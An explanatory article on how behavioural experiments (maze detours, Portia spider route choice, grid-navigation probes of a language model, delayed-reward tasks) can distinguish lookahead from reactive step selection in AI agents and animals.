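# Behavioral tests that separate lookahead from reactive step selection in AI agents

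## What is the difference between looking ahead and choosing each step by present cues?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly acting on an environment, such as a game, a website or a computer's file system. The program receives an observation, chooses an action and carries it out, and the environment returns a new observation that reflects the change. This loop ends when the agent completes the task, gives up or runs out of time. In many recent agents, a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, chooses the actions. The surrounding software puts the task and the latest observation into the model's input and reads the next action from its output. Researchers call an agent's way of choosing actions its policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy in its general form as a mapping from the history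 so far and the goal to the next action.

The loop does not specify how the agent chooses. In lookahead, the agent works out, at the moment of choosing, what later states its options lead to, and chooses on that basis. In reactive step selection, it chooses from the present situation and stored tendencies, without working out any later state. Both produce one action per turn, so an agent that simulates ten moves, makes one and then simulates again leaves the same kind of record as an agent that reacts to its present situation.

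### What success on a long task implies

People disagree about what an agent's success on a long task shows. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that long-task ability and "wanting" are "two sides of the same coin". In his behaviorist sense of the word, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves already shows a limited form of this. Soares has in mind tasks such as a new large-scale engineering project or a series of novels with much foreshadowing. The world in which such tasks take place is large, partly unobserved, and prone to upset plans, so a system that switches to a new target at every obstacle will not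 reliably finish them. A system that does finish, he argues, is probably one that keeps returning to the same target whatever gets in its way.

Soares warned that his point was vague and close to tautological. A reviewer whose assessment appears below the post agreed that the two properties are linked but found the link obvious, and complained that the post was unclear about what it was arguing for and against.

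On the opposing view, a long task is a chain of short ones, and an agent that gets each step right will reach the end without looking ahead. Richens and colleagues trace this idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without an internal representation of the world.

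*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a large-scale demonstration using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Earlier work had found that language models asked for the complete list of moves usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops sharply beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting arrangement. Several calls answered the same step independently, and the system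 accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to accompany confused reasoning.

The system made no errors in over a million steps, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The mathematics of voting explains how. Suppose a single call gives the right move with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

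p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step and no voting, the chance of a perfect run is almost zero. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per step, which by the formula raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%. None of the calls required looking beyond the next position.

This is good evidence that local steps can complete a very long task. It bears less directly on Soares's argument. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (following it), and they tested execution, since every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks. Each move in the puzzle also has exactly one result, whereas Soares was writing about worlds in which plans fail. Meyerson and colleagues also leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break into steps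 small enough for this method.

Soares defines wanting by behaviour and makes no claim about internal states, so his argument does not show whether an agent that keeps returning to its target is looking ahead. An agent with a good stored response for every position would also get back on course after a push, because the new position has a stored response too. It would meet Soares's definition over the range of obstacles its training covered, without ever working out a later state. Only an obstacle that is new to the agent would test this explanation.

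### Four ways of choosing

A maze with two rooms illustrates the difference. An agent starts at a junction. Turning left takes it straight to room A, which is worth 1 point. Turning right takes it into a corridor worth no points, and one more move takes it to room B, which is worth 10. The agent can't see room B from the junction, and the run ends when it enters either room. Later points count for slightly less, because each move of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ = 0.9.

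The simplest way to choose a step is by immediate cues. The agent compares the points available one step away, finds 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and goes left.

An agent that chooses by cached value consults a stored score for each action, learned from past outcomes. The score usually stands for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking the action. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a modelling paper on how animals learn the layout of a place, gives the standard definition and the condition that the best possible scores satisfy, known as the Bellman equation:

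Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state s, s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If an action can have several results, the equation averages over them. In the maze, left scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and right scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. At the junction, the agent only compares these two numbers and goes right.

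The successor representation splits that number into its parts. The agent stores a prediction of which states usually follow an action and, separately, what each state is worth. Russek and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define the stored prediction, M(s, s′), as the discounted number of future visits to state s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and behaves as usual. The value of a state is then a weighted sum:

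V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′).

The stored entries for a right turn are 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the corridor and 0.81 for room B. Multiplying each entry by the reward at that place and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 8.1 = 8.1. The entries for a left turn are 1 for the junction and 0.9 for room A, and the same calculation gives 0.9. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several kinds of reward, gives the formula for the matrix of these entries as M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T holds the probability of each one-step transition under the agent's usual behaviour. The identity matrix I counts the present state, and each later term counts the states one move further on. An agent can learn M gradually from experience, so it doesn't have to add up this series when it chooses.

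Lookahead uses a world model, an internal prediction of which state follows from which action. At the junction, the agent uses this model to calculate the value of each route, so neither value has to be stored in advance. Going left leads to room A and 1 point. Going right leads to the corridor, and one more move leads to room B and 10 points. After discounting, the left route is worth 0.9 and the right route is worth 8.1, so the agent goes right.

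| Way of choosing | What the agent has stored | What it works out at the junction | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cue | Nothing about later places | The points at the next place | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Cached value | One score for each action | Which score is higher | 0.9 | 8.1 | Right |
| Successor representation | Which places usually follow each action; what each place is worth | A weighted sum | 0.9 | 8.1 | Right |
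| Lookahead | Which place follows from each single move; what each place is worth | The path, and then its total | 0.9 | 8.1 | Right |

The successor representation is hard to classify. Unlike a cached value, it carries information about room B, so *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* places it between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. But the agent retrieves this prediction from storage instead of working out at the junction where the right turn leads. By the definition above, it is therefore the most far-sighted form of reactive step selection.

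An observer who sees the agent turn right can rule out only the immediate-cue rule. The other three ways of choosing produce the same move, and even the same scores. Their choices differ only under altered conditions, for instance when a distant reward or path changes after learning.

A left turn is also hard to interpret, because agents can make this wrong choice for different reasons. An agent that looks ahead by only one move compares 1 point with 0 and goes left, just as an agent following the immediate-cue rule would. An agent that relies on cached values also goes left if its training never took it down the corridor.

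Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that the step-by-step reasoning of language models is a poor basis for long tasks. They describe such reasoning as a step-wise greedy policy, which takes whichever action scores best on a local evaluation. They prove that for any fixed scoring that ranks one action above another in some state, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns nothing while the best path earns an arbitrarily large reward. In the maze, the immediate-cue rule would still choose room A even if room B held ten million points. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths and ranks them by their accumulated local scores, does not remove the problem, because for any number of candidates there is an environment in which it discards the best path at the first step.

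The proof fixes the scores first and then picks an environment where they fail. That is reasonable for an agent entering an unfamiliar environment, but the proof does not apply to an agent whose scores come from long experience of the environment. Wang and colleagues say they do not assume the scores reflect future return. The 8.1 in the maze is a local score because the agent reads it at the junction, and it points in the correct direction. Wang and colleagues also make a modelling choice when they describe language-model reasoning as greedy. If a model writes, before it moves, that turning right leads to a corridor and the corridor leads to room B, it has looked ahead in text. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this on a given task and whether the written steps determine the action.

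### When the foresight happens

Training set the cached score for going right to 8.1 because that move eventually leads to room B.

Suppose all scores start at zero, and each time the agent leaves a place, it resets the score of its action there to the reward at that place plus 0.9 times the best score at the next place. On its first trip to the right, the agent finds 10 points in room B and stores that value for the room. The scores at the junction and in the corridor stay at zero because the agent updated them before it reached the points. On the second trip, the score for moving along the corridor rises to 9. On the third, the score for turning right at the junction rises to 8.1. The value spreads back one place per trip, and the agent never represents the whole path. The corridor contains no reward, but it now has a high score because it regularly precedes one. Animal psychologists call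 this kind of learning conditioned reinforcement.

Because the early scores are higher for going left, the process needs some way to make the agent go right in the meantime, such as a habit of trying random actions. The results remain in the scores after training ends. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train an agent by reward, as planning offline and embedding long-range decisions in the model's parameters. They say the agent therefore cannot revise an early commitment while it is acting.

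Foresight in training and foresight at the moment of choice can therefore produce the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. Soares gives an example from evolution, though he uses it to make a different point. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and in the ancestral environment pursuing these led to many descendants. An alien observing them might have concluded that they were trying to maximise their number of descendants. The invention of birth control exposed the difference between wanting those things and wanting descendants. Selection over many generations had shaped human desires in ways that produced many descendants, without any individual needing to have that outcome in mind.

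Lookahead can also happen before the agent reaches the junction. Suppose the agent carries a note with the instructions "right, then straight on", written by a human, another program, or the agent itself an hour earlier. Whoever wrote the note looked ahead, but when the agent reads it and turns right, it is responding to a present cue, because the note is part of what it currently observes. The agent needs no world model and no cached value for the right turn to follow the note, and it will collect the 10 points.

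The calls in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues were in this position, with the strategy in the prompt serving as the note. Many language-model agents also write a plan at the start and keep it in their input as they work. If the agent wrote the plan itself, then the agent as a whole looked ahead once, when it wrote the plan. The later steps carry out that decision and add no further evidence of lookahead. This changes when the plan fails. If the agent finds the corridor blocked and the note has no instruction for that event, it must fall back on cues or stored values, or work out a new route. A plan that covered every possible surprise would need a branch for each one, and an unpredictable setting soon produces too many branches to write down. Soares's argument is strongest in such settings, where the Towers of Hanoi demonstration is least informative.

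### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that an agent "plans" often run together three separate matters. The first is capacity: can the agent look ahead at all? That requires, at least, usable information about what its actions lead to. Richens and colleagues proved a result about this. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and that succeed with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. From the choices of any such agent, they show, one can reconstruct the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

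√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent goals that require it to pursue one of two incompatible outcomes. A competent agent pursues the more achievable one, so its first move shows which one that is, and a series of such comparisons narrows down an event's probability. If the event has a 50% chance and the agent always performs optimally, sequences of 51 sub-goals reduce the error to 0.1. The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction still worked well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

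Richens and colleagues also proved that even perfect performance may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Competence over many multi-step goals, by contrast, implies knowledge of consequences, which counts against Brooks's hope of doing without a model. But Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The theorem also does not cover an agent that is good at only one long task, like the one in the maze.

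Whether an agent can look ahead is a separate question from whether it does so at a particular choice in a particular task. An agent may have an accurate map of a maze and still turn right because its cached score for that turn is high. People do the same when they walk a familiar route home. An agent that can look ahead in one setting can't automatically do so in another, and even within a task it may look ahead at a difficult junction and rely on stored responses everywhere else.

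An agent that looks ahead may not need to do so to succeed. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests one way to test this. They had a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a graph, and compared greedy choice, beam search and lookahead. When they forced a correct first step, the three strategies performed equally well, and when they forced a tempting but wrong one, all three failed. The advantage of lookahead in that task therefore came from getting the first step right. The same is true of the maze. An immediate-cue agent placed in the corridor will walk on to room B, because the 10 points are now the next thing in front of it. If an agent simulates both paths at the junction but its cached scores already favour the path to room B, removing the simulation would not change its choice or its 10 points.

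## What does taking a detour show?

A detour task puts an obstacle between an agent and its goal, so that the agent must first move away from the goal to reach it. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave such tasks to chimpanzees, dogs and chickens early in the twentieth century. He believed they were good tests of whether an animal works out its route before it moves. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 studies on at least 96 species and finds surprisingly little agreement on what a successful detour requires of the animal.

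In the strict sense, a route is a detour if even the shortest path to the goal begins by increasing the distance to it. An agent that always reduces its distance to the goal cannot take such a path. In the grid below, with cells written as (column, row), the start S is at (2, 2), the goal G is at (4, 2), and a wall, marked #, fills (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Its distance from the goal is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them.

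```
row 4    .  .  .  .  .
row 3    .  .  #  .  .
row 2    .  S  #  G  .
row 1    .  .  #  .  .
column   1  2  3  4  5
```

The agent starts at a distance of 2. The wall blocks a move to the right, and the other three moves all lead to cells at a distance of 3, so an agent that accepts only distance-reducing moves stops here. An agent that settles for the least bad move also fails, because the best next move from any of those three cells is back to the start, and it shuttles between two cells forever. The shortest path goes up to (2, 4), across to (4, 4) and down to the goal. The distance along this path is 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

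An agent that gets round this wall is therefore not following the distance-reducing rule. Other reactive rules remain possible.

### Getting round a wall without looking ahead

Bug algorithms are a family of simple navigation rules from robotics. In one version, the agent heads for the goal until it meets a wall, then turns and follows the wall, keeping it on the same side, until it can take a clear row or column to the goal. An agent that turns upward at the wall follows it over the top and reaches the goal in six moves, the shortest path. An agent that turns downward runs into the edge of the grid, follows the edge all the way round the left side, and arrives after ten moves. Neither agent ever works out a later position, and whether it looks efficient depends on which way it happens to turn.

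Robots have passed a detour test first given to chicks. In the original test, a chick saw a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn away from it and choose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a replication with robots that had no map and no internal record of where the goal was. The robots explored, guided by their sensors and the shape of the box, and 22 out of 24 chose a correct compartment, about as many as the chicks. This shows that an agent can solve the task without representing the goal's position, although, as Kabadayi and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish how chicks solve it.

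A reactive agent can also learn to take a detour through repetition. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that each failed attempt and collision with the barrier weakens an animal's tendency to take the direct path, until its tendency to take the indirect path is stronger. The animal then chooses the detour based on a value cached from earlier trials. Edward Thorndike had already seen a sign of this in chickens, which tended to ignore a newly opened shortcut after 75 to 80 trials on a roundabout path. Mazes whose paths change after the animal has learned them test for such habits more systematically.

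### The transparent cylinder

In the cylinder task, the experimenter puts food in the middle of a tube that is open at both ends. The animal first practises with an opaque tube and learns to take the food through an opening. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food but has to go to an open end instead of reaching straight for it and hitting the wall. MacLean and colleagues gave this task to 36 species of mammals and birds in a 2014 comparison. The great apes did best, and species with larger brains in absolute terms tended to score higher.

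The practice phase limits what a good score can show. By the test, the animal has learned where the opening is, so it can succeed by repeating the learned response "go to the side", provided it can hold back from reaching straight for the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore treat detours with a continuously visible goal mainly as tests of inhibition, the ability to suppress a strong first response. Many species do better around an opaque barrier than around a transparent one of the same shape, and detours become easier as the goal moves farther away. Both changes weaken the urge to go straight for the goal without making the route easier to work out.

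Later findings have made even the inhibition score hard to interpret. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws scored as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. Parrots scored poorly, although their forebrains are about as rich in neurons as those of corvids. An animal that has never encountered glass may also fail because it doesn't know glass is solid. A study of marmosets separated two abilities involved in a similar task with a transparent box. Damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex impaired the monkeys' restraint, while damage to another part impaired their ability to apply what they had learned with an opaque box.

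An animal can pass a detour test through restraint and a learned response, without looking ahead. It can also fail with the correct route in mind because it lunges at the food.

### Choosing a route before setting off

A stronger design makes the animal commit to one of two routes and then hides the goal. The best-known experiments use *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by long, indirect paths. *Portia* has a brain that would fit on a pinhead, but it sees detail exceptionally well for its size.

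*Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) describes experiments in which each spider began on a 25-centimetre-high platform. From there it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod. Each route rose from the floor as a vertical pole, then ran horizontally to a dish. One dish held a lure, a dead spider that the experimenters jiggled with a magnet until the test spider turned towards it. To reach the lure, the test spider had to climb down, cross the floor and climb the correct pole. After leaving the platform, it could not see the lure again until late in the route. The experimenters scored its choice by the first pole it touched. All the spiders came from the laboratory, none had met a detour problem before, and each took the test once.

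Tarsitano and Jackson built six layouts and put the lure in either dish at random, which gave 12 set-ups. They compared spiders that faced the same two poles with the lure in different places. A spider that simply preferred the nearer pole, or clockwise routes, would pick the same pole wherever the lure was. Across the 624 spiders tested, the lure's position significantly affected which pole they chose in five of the six layouts. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the two dishes.

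Half of these routes began roughly in the direction of the lure, so they were not strictly detours. But in two layouts both routes first led away from the lure, and the spiders favoured the correct pole in each. In some layouts they had to walk past the wrong pole to reach the correct one, so climbing the first pole they met would also have failed. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule that would explain the choices and found none.

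Many spiders touched neither pole, and most of these wandered about the floor and left. The proportion that chose a pole varied between set-ups, but there was no evidence that the accuracy of those choices did. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider sets out only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the spiders that chose a route than about how often *Portia* can find one.

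Spiders on the wrong route also gave up more often than spiders on the correct one. Almost half of them stopped at the top of the first pole, where the lure was out of sight on either route. They might have noticed that the view from there did not match what they had seen from the platform, but Tarsitano and Jackson say the cue is unknown.

*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) extended the design to 15 species of jumping spider, and all 15 chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes the apparatus, which stood in a pan of water. These spiders avoid water, and the walkways were the only dry way across. One led to lures made from prey spiders and the other to pieces of leaf of a similar size. After the test spider had climbed down from its tower,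 the experimenters removed the lures and the leaves, so it could no longer steer by the sight of the prey. *Arthropod Intelligence?* reports totals of 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect ones, or 94% correct. Each spider had a single trial and no earlier experience of the apparatus, so it could not have relied on a cached value learned there.

Before they leave the tower, the spiders scan, turning on the spot and fixing their main eyes on one object after another. The simplest rival explanation is that a spider's gaze follows the walkway from the prey back to its pole, and the spider then heads for the pole. It would need no internal map of the apparatus, and once on the floor it would be walking towards an object in front of it. Kabadayi and colleagues report that some researchers, including Tarsitano, attribute such detours to step-by-step processes like this, which rely on visual scanning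 or on following surfaces. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an account in which *Portia* plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route.

Even so, tracing a path by eye meets the definition of lookahead, because the spider finds out which pole leads to the prey before it sets off and uses that to decide where to go. It searches the real walkway, whereas a chess program searches a model of the board. This is close to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model, but the spider inspects later steps as well as the next one. Cross and Jackson go further, proposing that the choices exemplify "genuine cognition based on representation". The spider must at least remember which pole to go to, but its choices do not show that it represents the rest of the route.

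*Portia* also appears to remember the prey. In a separate experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, spiders saw a display of prey from one tower, lost sight of it, and saw it again from a second tower near the end of a detour, up to 21 minutes later. Fewer spiders completed the crossing when the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to one, than when it had stayed the same.

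In a further experiment, reported in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), Cross and Jackson gave the spider one roundabout walkway and sometimes a direct causeway as well. The walkway began in the direction away from the prey. With no causeway, 38 of 60 spiders went to the walkway and 22 went to the platform edge facing the prey, where there was only water. With the causeway, only 11 of 60 chose the walkway. None of 49 spiders chose it when the display held leaves instead of prey, so the walkway was not attractive in itself. However, a reactive agent could pass this test more easily than one with two walkways. An agent following the rule "go towards the prey if the way is dry, and otherwise take any dry path" would produce the same pattern without information about where the walkway leads. Cross and Jackson reject such simple-rule accounts because of *Portia*'s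 planning in several different settings, so their argument does not rest on this experiment alone.

Cross and colleagues regard the spiders' ability as innate rather than learned, since naive spiders show it on their first trial. The spiders may have evolved a way of scanning that works on many layouts. But each spider still has to scan the layout in front of it, and the result depends on where the prey is, so a stored preference for one pole could not produce that result.

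### Detours for AI agents

The Animal-AI environment tests AI agents on tasks from animal research. An agent searches for food among walls, ramps and other obstacles in a simulated three-dimensional arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) used 40 of these tasks to compare language models with children and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The children outperformed the language models, though much stronger language models have since replaced those tested. Even with newer models, a total score across many kinds of task would reveal little about how an agent chose its route around a wall.

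Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked more closely at one model, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to reach a goal one move at a time on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, written out as text. The model could see the whole grid and reason in text before each move. The grids ranged from open spaces with no walls to mazes without loops, which have only one route between any two cells. For each combination of size and wall density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten random grids. Arghal and colleagues counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

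Every move was correct in empty grids, but the distance-reducing rule is also perfect when there are no walls. The share of correct moves fell to 94.5% at the lowest wall density and 66.6% in the mazes. Mazes without loops are the better test, since every wrong turn leads to a dead end. But even there the percentage counts all moves alike, and an agent that enters the correct corridor and never turns back makes correct moves until the next junction, whether or not it has looked ahead. Accuracy on the first move at each junction would be more informative, and so would the scores of a distance-reducer and a wall-follower on the same grids.

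Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. This suggests that the model did not rely on a habit such as favouring one side of the grid.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model would move towards an object that resembles a goal. In one small grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves went towards it. In a third grid with two equally short paths, one of which held a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. That association alone does not explain why the model fetched the key more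 often when there was a door to open, in 100% of runs rather than 17%. But because the model also collected useless keys, a first step towards a key is poor evidence of lookahead unless the test includes a version in which the key has no use.

### What the model's internal activity contained

Arghal and colleagues then looked for signs of a map and a plan inside the model. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what each cell of the grid contained from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as it processes text. Using activations from before the model began to reason, the probe was right for about 70% of cells, and for 75.7% at best. A simpler linear probe was right for 39.1% on the same grids, which suggests that the model does not encode the map in a straightforward form. The best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average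 less than two cells off, but the probe recovered the walls poorly. A detour depends on where the walls are, while the distance-reducing rule needs only the positions of the agent and the goal, which the probe recovered most clearly.

The model recovered poorly even though the full grid remained in its input. Its actions fitted the decoded maps fairly well, with 82.5% of moves lying on a shortest path there. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were correct in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. In the loop-free mazes, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were correct in the decoded map, so this explanation is weakest where choosing a route is hardest.

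A second probe tested for a plan by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once. It could not use its guess for one move to help predict the next, so any structure in the sequence had to come from the model's activations. The best probe predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases after the model had reasoned, against 41.5% before. For longer sequences, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning, getting the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

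The result is evidence that the activations carry some information about later moves, but comparing it with chance overstates how much of that information must be a plan. Random guesses among four directions would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries. But routes through a grid contain straight runs, so a probe that could detect only the direction of the goal would often be correct by predicting five moves in that direction.

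The strongest test would be to change the map inside the model and see whether its move changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when the patch covered all layers, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The study therefore shows that the model held usable information about the grid and some of its coming moves, but not that this information determined the first step of a detour.

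### Which detours a reactive agent fails

A detour test could use a grid in which a wall separates the agent from the goal, with one corridor around it above and another below. The corridors are the same length, and the first step towards either one takes the agent one step further from the goal. The designer chooses one corridor at random and places a block eight moves in. The agent can see the map from the start, but the layout is new to it, and the test scores only its first move.

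The distance-reducing rule does not favor either corridor. A wall-follower that always turns upward chooses the open corridor half the time. So does an agent that simulates only seven moves ahead from the start, because the corridors do not differ until the eighth move. The position of the block therefore determines how far ahead an agent must look to pass the test, unless the agent traces the route backwards from the goal, as *Portia* may do. An agent that guesses on 20 such layouts has about a 2% chance of choosing the open corridor at least 15 times.

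Each feature rules out a way to succeed without lookahead. If one first step is more attractive, as it was when a key lay on one path, the agent can choose by that cue. If the wrong route fails at once, the agent only needs to check the next cell. If the agent is allowed to enter a corridor, find the block and return, it can succeed by exploring, as the robots did. Tarsitano and Jackson avoided this by scoring the first pole a spider touched.

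First attempts matter because later ones let the agent store an answer. Deliberation may also be easiest to observe on first attempts. Rats at a fork often pause and look back and forth between paths, while cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, represent possible outcomes. Kabadayi and colleagues note that this happens mostly when the problem is new and disappears with repetition, so they advise against repeated trials in detour tasks where the goal drops out of sight.

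It is harder to guarantee that a test is an AI agent's first attempt at this kind of problem. A laboratory-reared spider has never seen an aluminium walkway, but a model may have been trained on thousands of mazes. It could have learned to recognise a closed corridor by its look, without following it to the end. To rule this out, the test layouts have to differ from the training mazes in ways that make such recognition unreliable, and new coordinates alone are not enough. For most language models, nobody outside the developer knows what the training mazes were.

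## What does waiting for a larger reward show?

In a delay-of-gratification task, an agent chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. Choosing the larger one looks like acting to reach a later state, and psychologists often link delaying gratification to planning.

*Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) divides such tasks into two groups. In a delay choice task, the animal chooses once between the two rewards. In a delay maintenance task, the small reward stays available during the wait, so the animal has to keep to its decision. One example is the accumulation task, in which pieces of food pile up within reach until the animal starts eating. Another is the exchange task, in which the animal holds a piece of food and can trade it for something better if the food is uneaten when the delay ends.

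### Apes and crows

*Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* reports a delay choice experiment in which the larger reward came after one or two minutes. Chimpanzees chose the larger reward on 63.9% of trials with the one-minute delay and 54.5% with the two-minute delay. Bonobos chose it on 55.3% and 47.3%, respectively. The apes' choices therefore depended on the length of the delay. But the apes chose repeatedly, so they could have learned from earlier trials how long each wait lasted.

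In *Corvids can decide if a future exchange is worth waiting for*, Dufour, Wascher and colleagues (2011) gave carrion crows and ravens exchange tasks with waits of up to five minutes. Some birds put the food down or hid it during the wait, including all those that waited longest. Scientific American's *Self-Controlled Crows Ace the Marshmallow Test* reports other tests, with delays of up to ten minutes, in which birds holding a piece of bread would wait for sausage but not for a second piece of bread. A high stored value for sausage would explain this. The better food may also be in sight during the wait. In the version that *Familiarity with the experimenter influences the performance of Common ravens (Corvus corax)* describes, it lay in the experimenter's other palm throughout, so the bird could respond to a present cue.

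Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, removed that cue. They first taught two chimpanzees and two orangutans to trade a metal strip for a piece of banana, which took 5 to 14 practice trials. In the test, an ape chose one of four objects from a tray. Fifteen minutes later, a different experimenter asked for the strip at a place out of sight of the tray. One chimpanzee chose the strip, kept it and traded it in 9 of 13 trials, and a male orangutan did so in 11 of 13. An ape choosing at random would pick the strip in 9 or more of 13 trials about one time in a thousand. A female orangutan picked the strip in 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because the male took it from her each time. The second chimpanzee refused to take part in this version.

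The apes did not have to resist eating anything, so this experiment tested whether they would keep an item for later more than whether they could wait. Osvath and Persson acknowledge that two learned responses could explain the result. An ape may have picked the strip because training had made it attractive, then handed it over because handing it to a human had brought food before. Neither step requires the ape to foresee the exchange. But chimpanzees in a 2008 study by Dufour and Sterck had also practised extensively with their exchange item, and they failed when the trade came an hour later. Osvath and Persson conclude that success takes more than a learned liking for the object. The other factor could be lookahead, but they suggest it could also be long experience of humans as reliable trading partners, which most of their apes had.

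### How much a later reward counts

The discount factor γ from the maze example determines when waiting is worthwhile. A reward r that arrives after t steps has a present value of

V = r · γ^t.

Suppose an agent can have 3 points now or 10 points after 20 steps. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.95^20 = 3.58, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.90, it is worth 1.22, so the agent takes the 3 points. The break-even γ is about 0.942. An agent with γ = 0.90 would still wait up to 11 steps for the 10 points.

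Both agents could be using cached values. As in the maze, conditioned reinforcement can build up a stored score for waiting, here 3.58, that leads to the same choice as lookahead with the same discount factor. Patience therefore shows how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, but not whether it worked out the later state.

Animals and people usually depart from this formula. They discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, which researchers often describe with a hyperbolic formula, V = r / (1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. This kind of discounting can reverse a preference. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* describes such a reversal in people, many of whom prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but $100 in a year to $50 in six months. With k = 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth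 $40 now, which is less than $50. If both payments are delayed by another six months, the $50 is worth $20 now and the $100 is worth $25. With a constant γ, the extra delay would shrink both values by the same factor and leave the preference unchanged. A reversal therefore reveals the shape of the discounting, but not whether the values were stored or calculated.

Neither formula explains why an agent that knows the delay would start waiting and then give up, since the larger reward gains value as it gets closer. Ten steps into the wait, the 10 points are worth 5.99 to the agent with γ = 0.95. If it quits then, it may have lost confidence that the reward will come, or its choices may be partly random.

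### Refusing to wait with the reward in mind

An agent may also foresee the larger reward and have good reason not to wait for it. Miller and colleagues note that waiting uses time, another animal may get to the food first, and a predator may end the opportunity.

Suppose an agent does not discount, but believes that the reward has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step. The chance that the reward is still there after 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the 10 points are worth 1.22, the same as for the agent with γ = 0.90. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the agent doubts the reward will last, discounts later rewards, or fails to look ahead.

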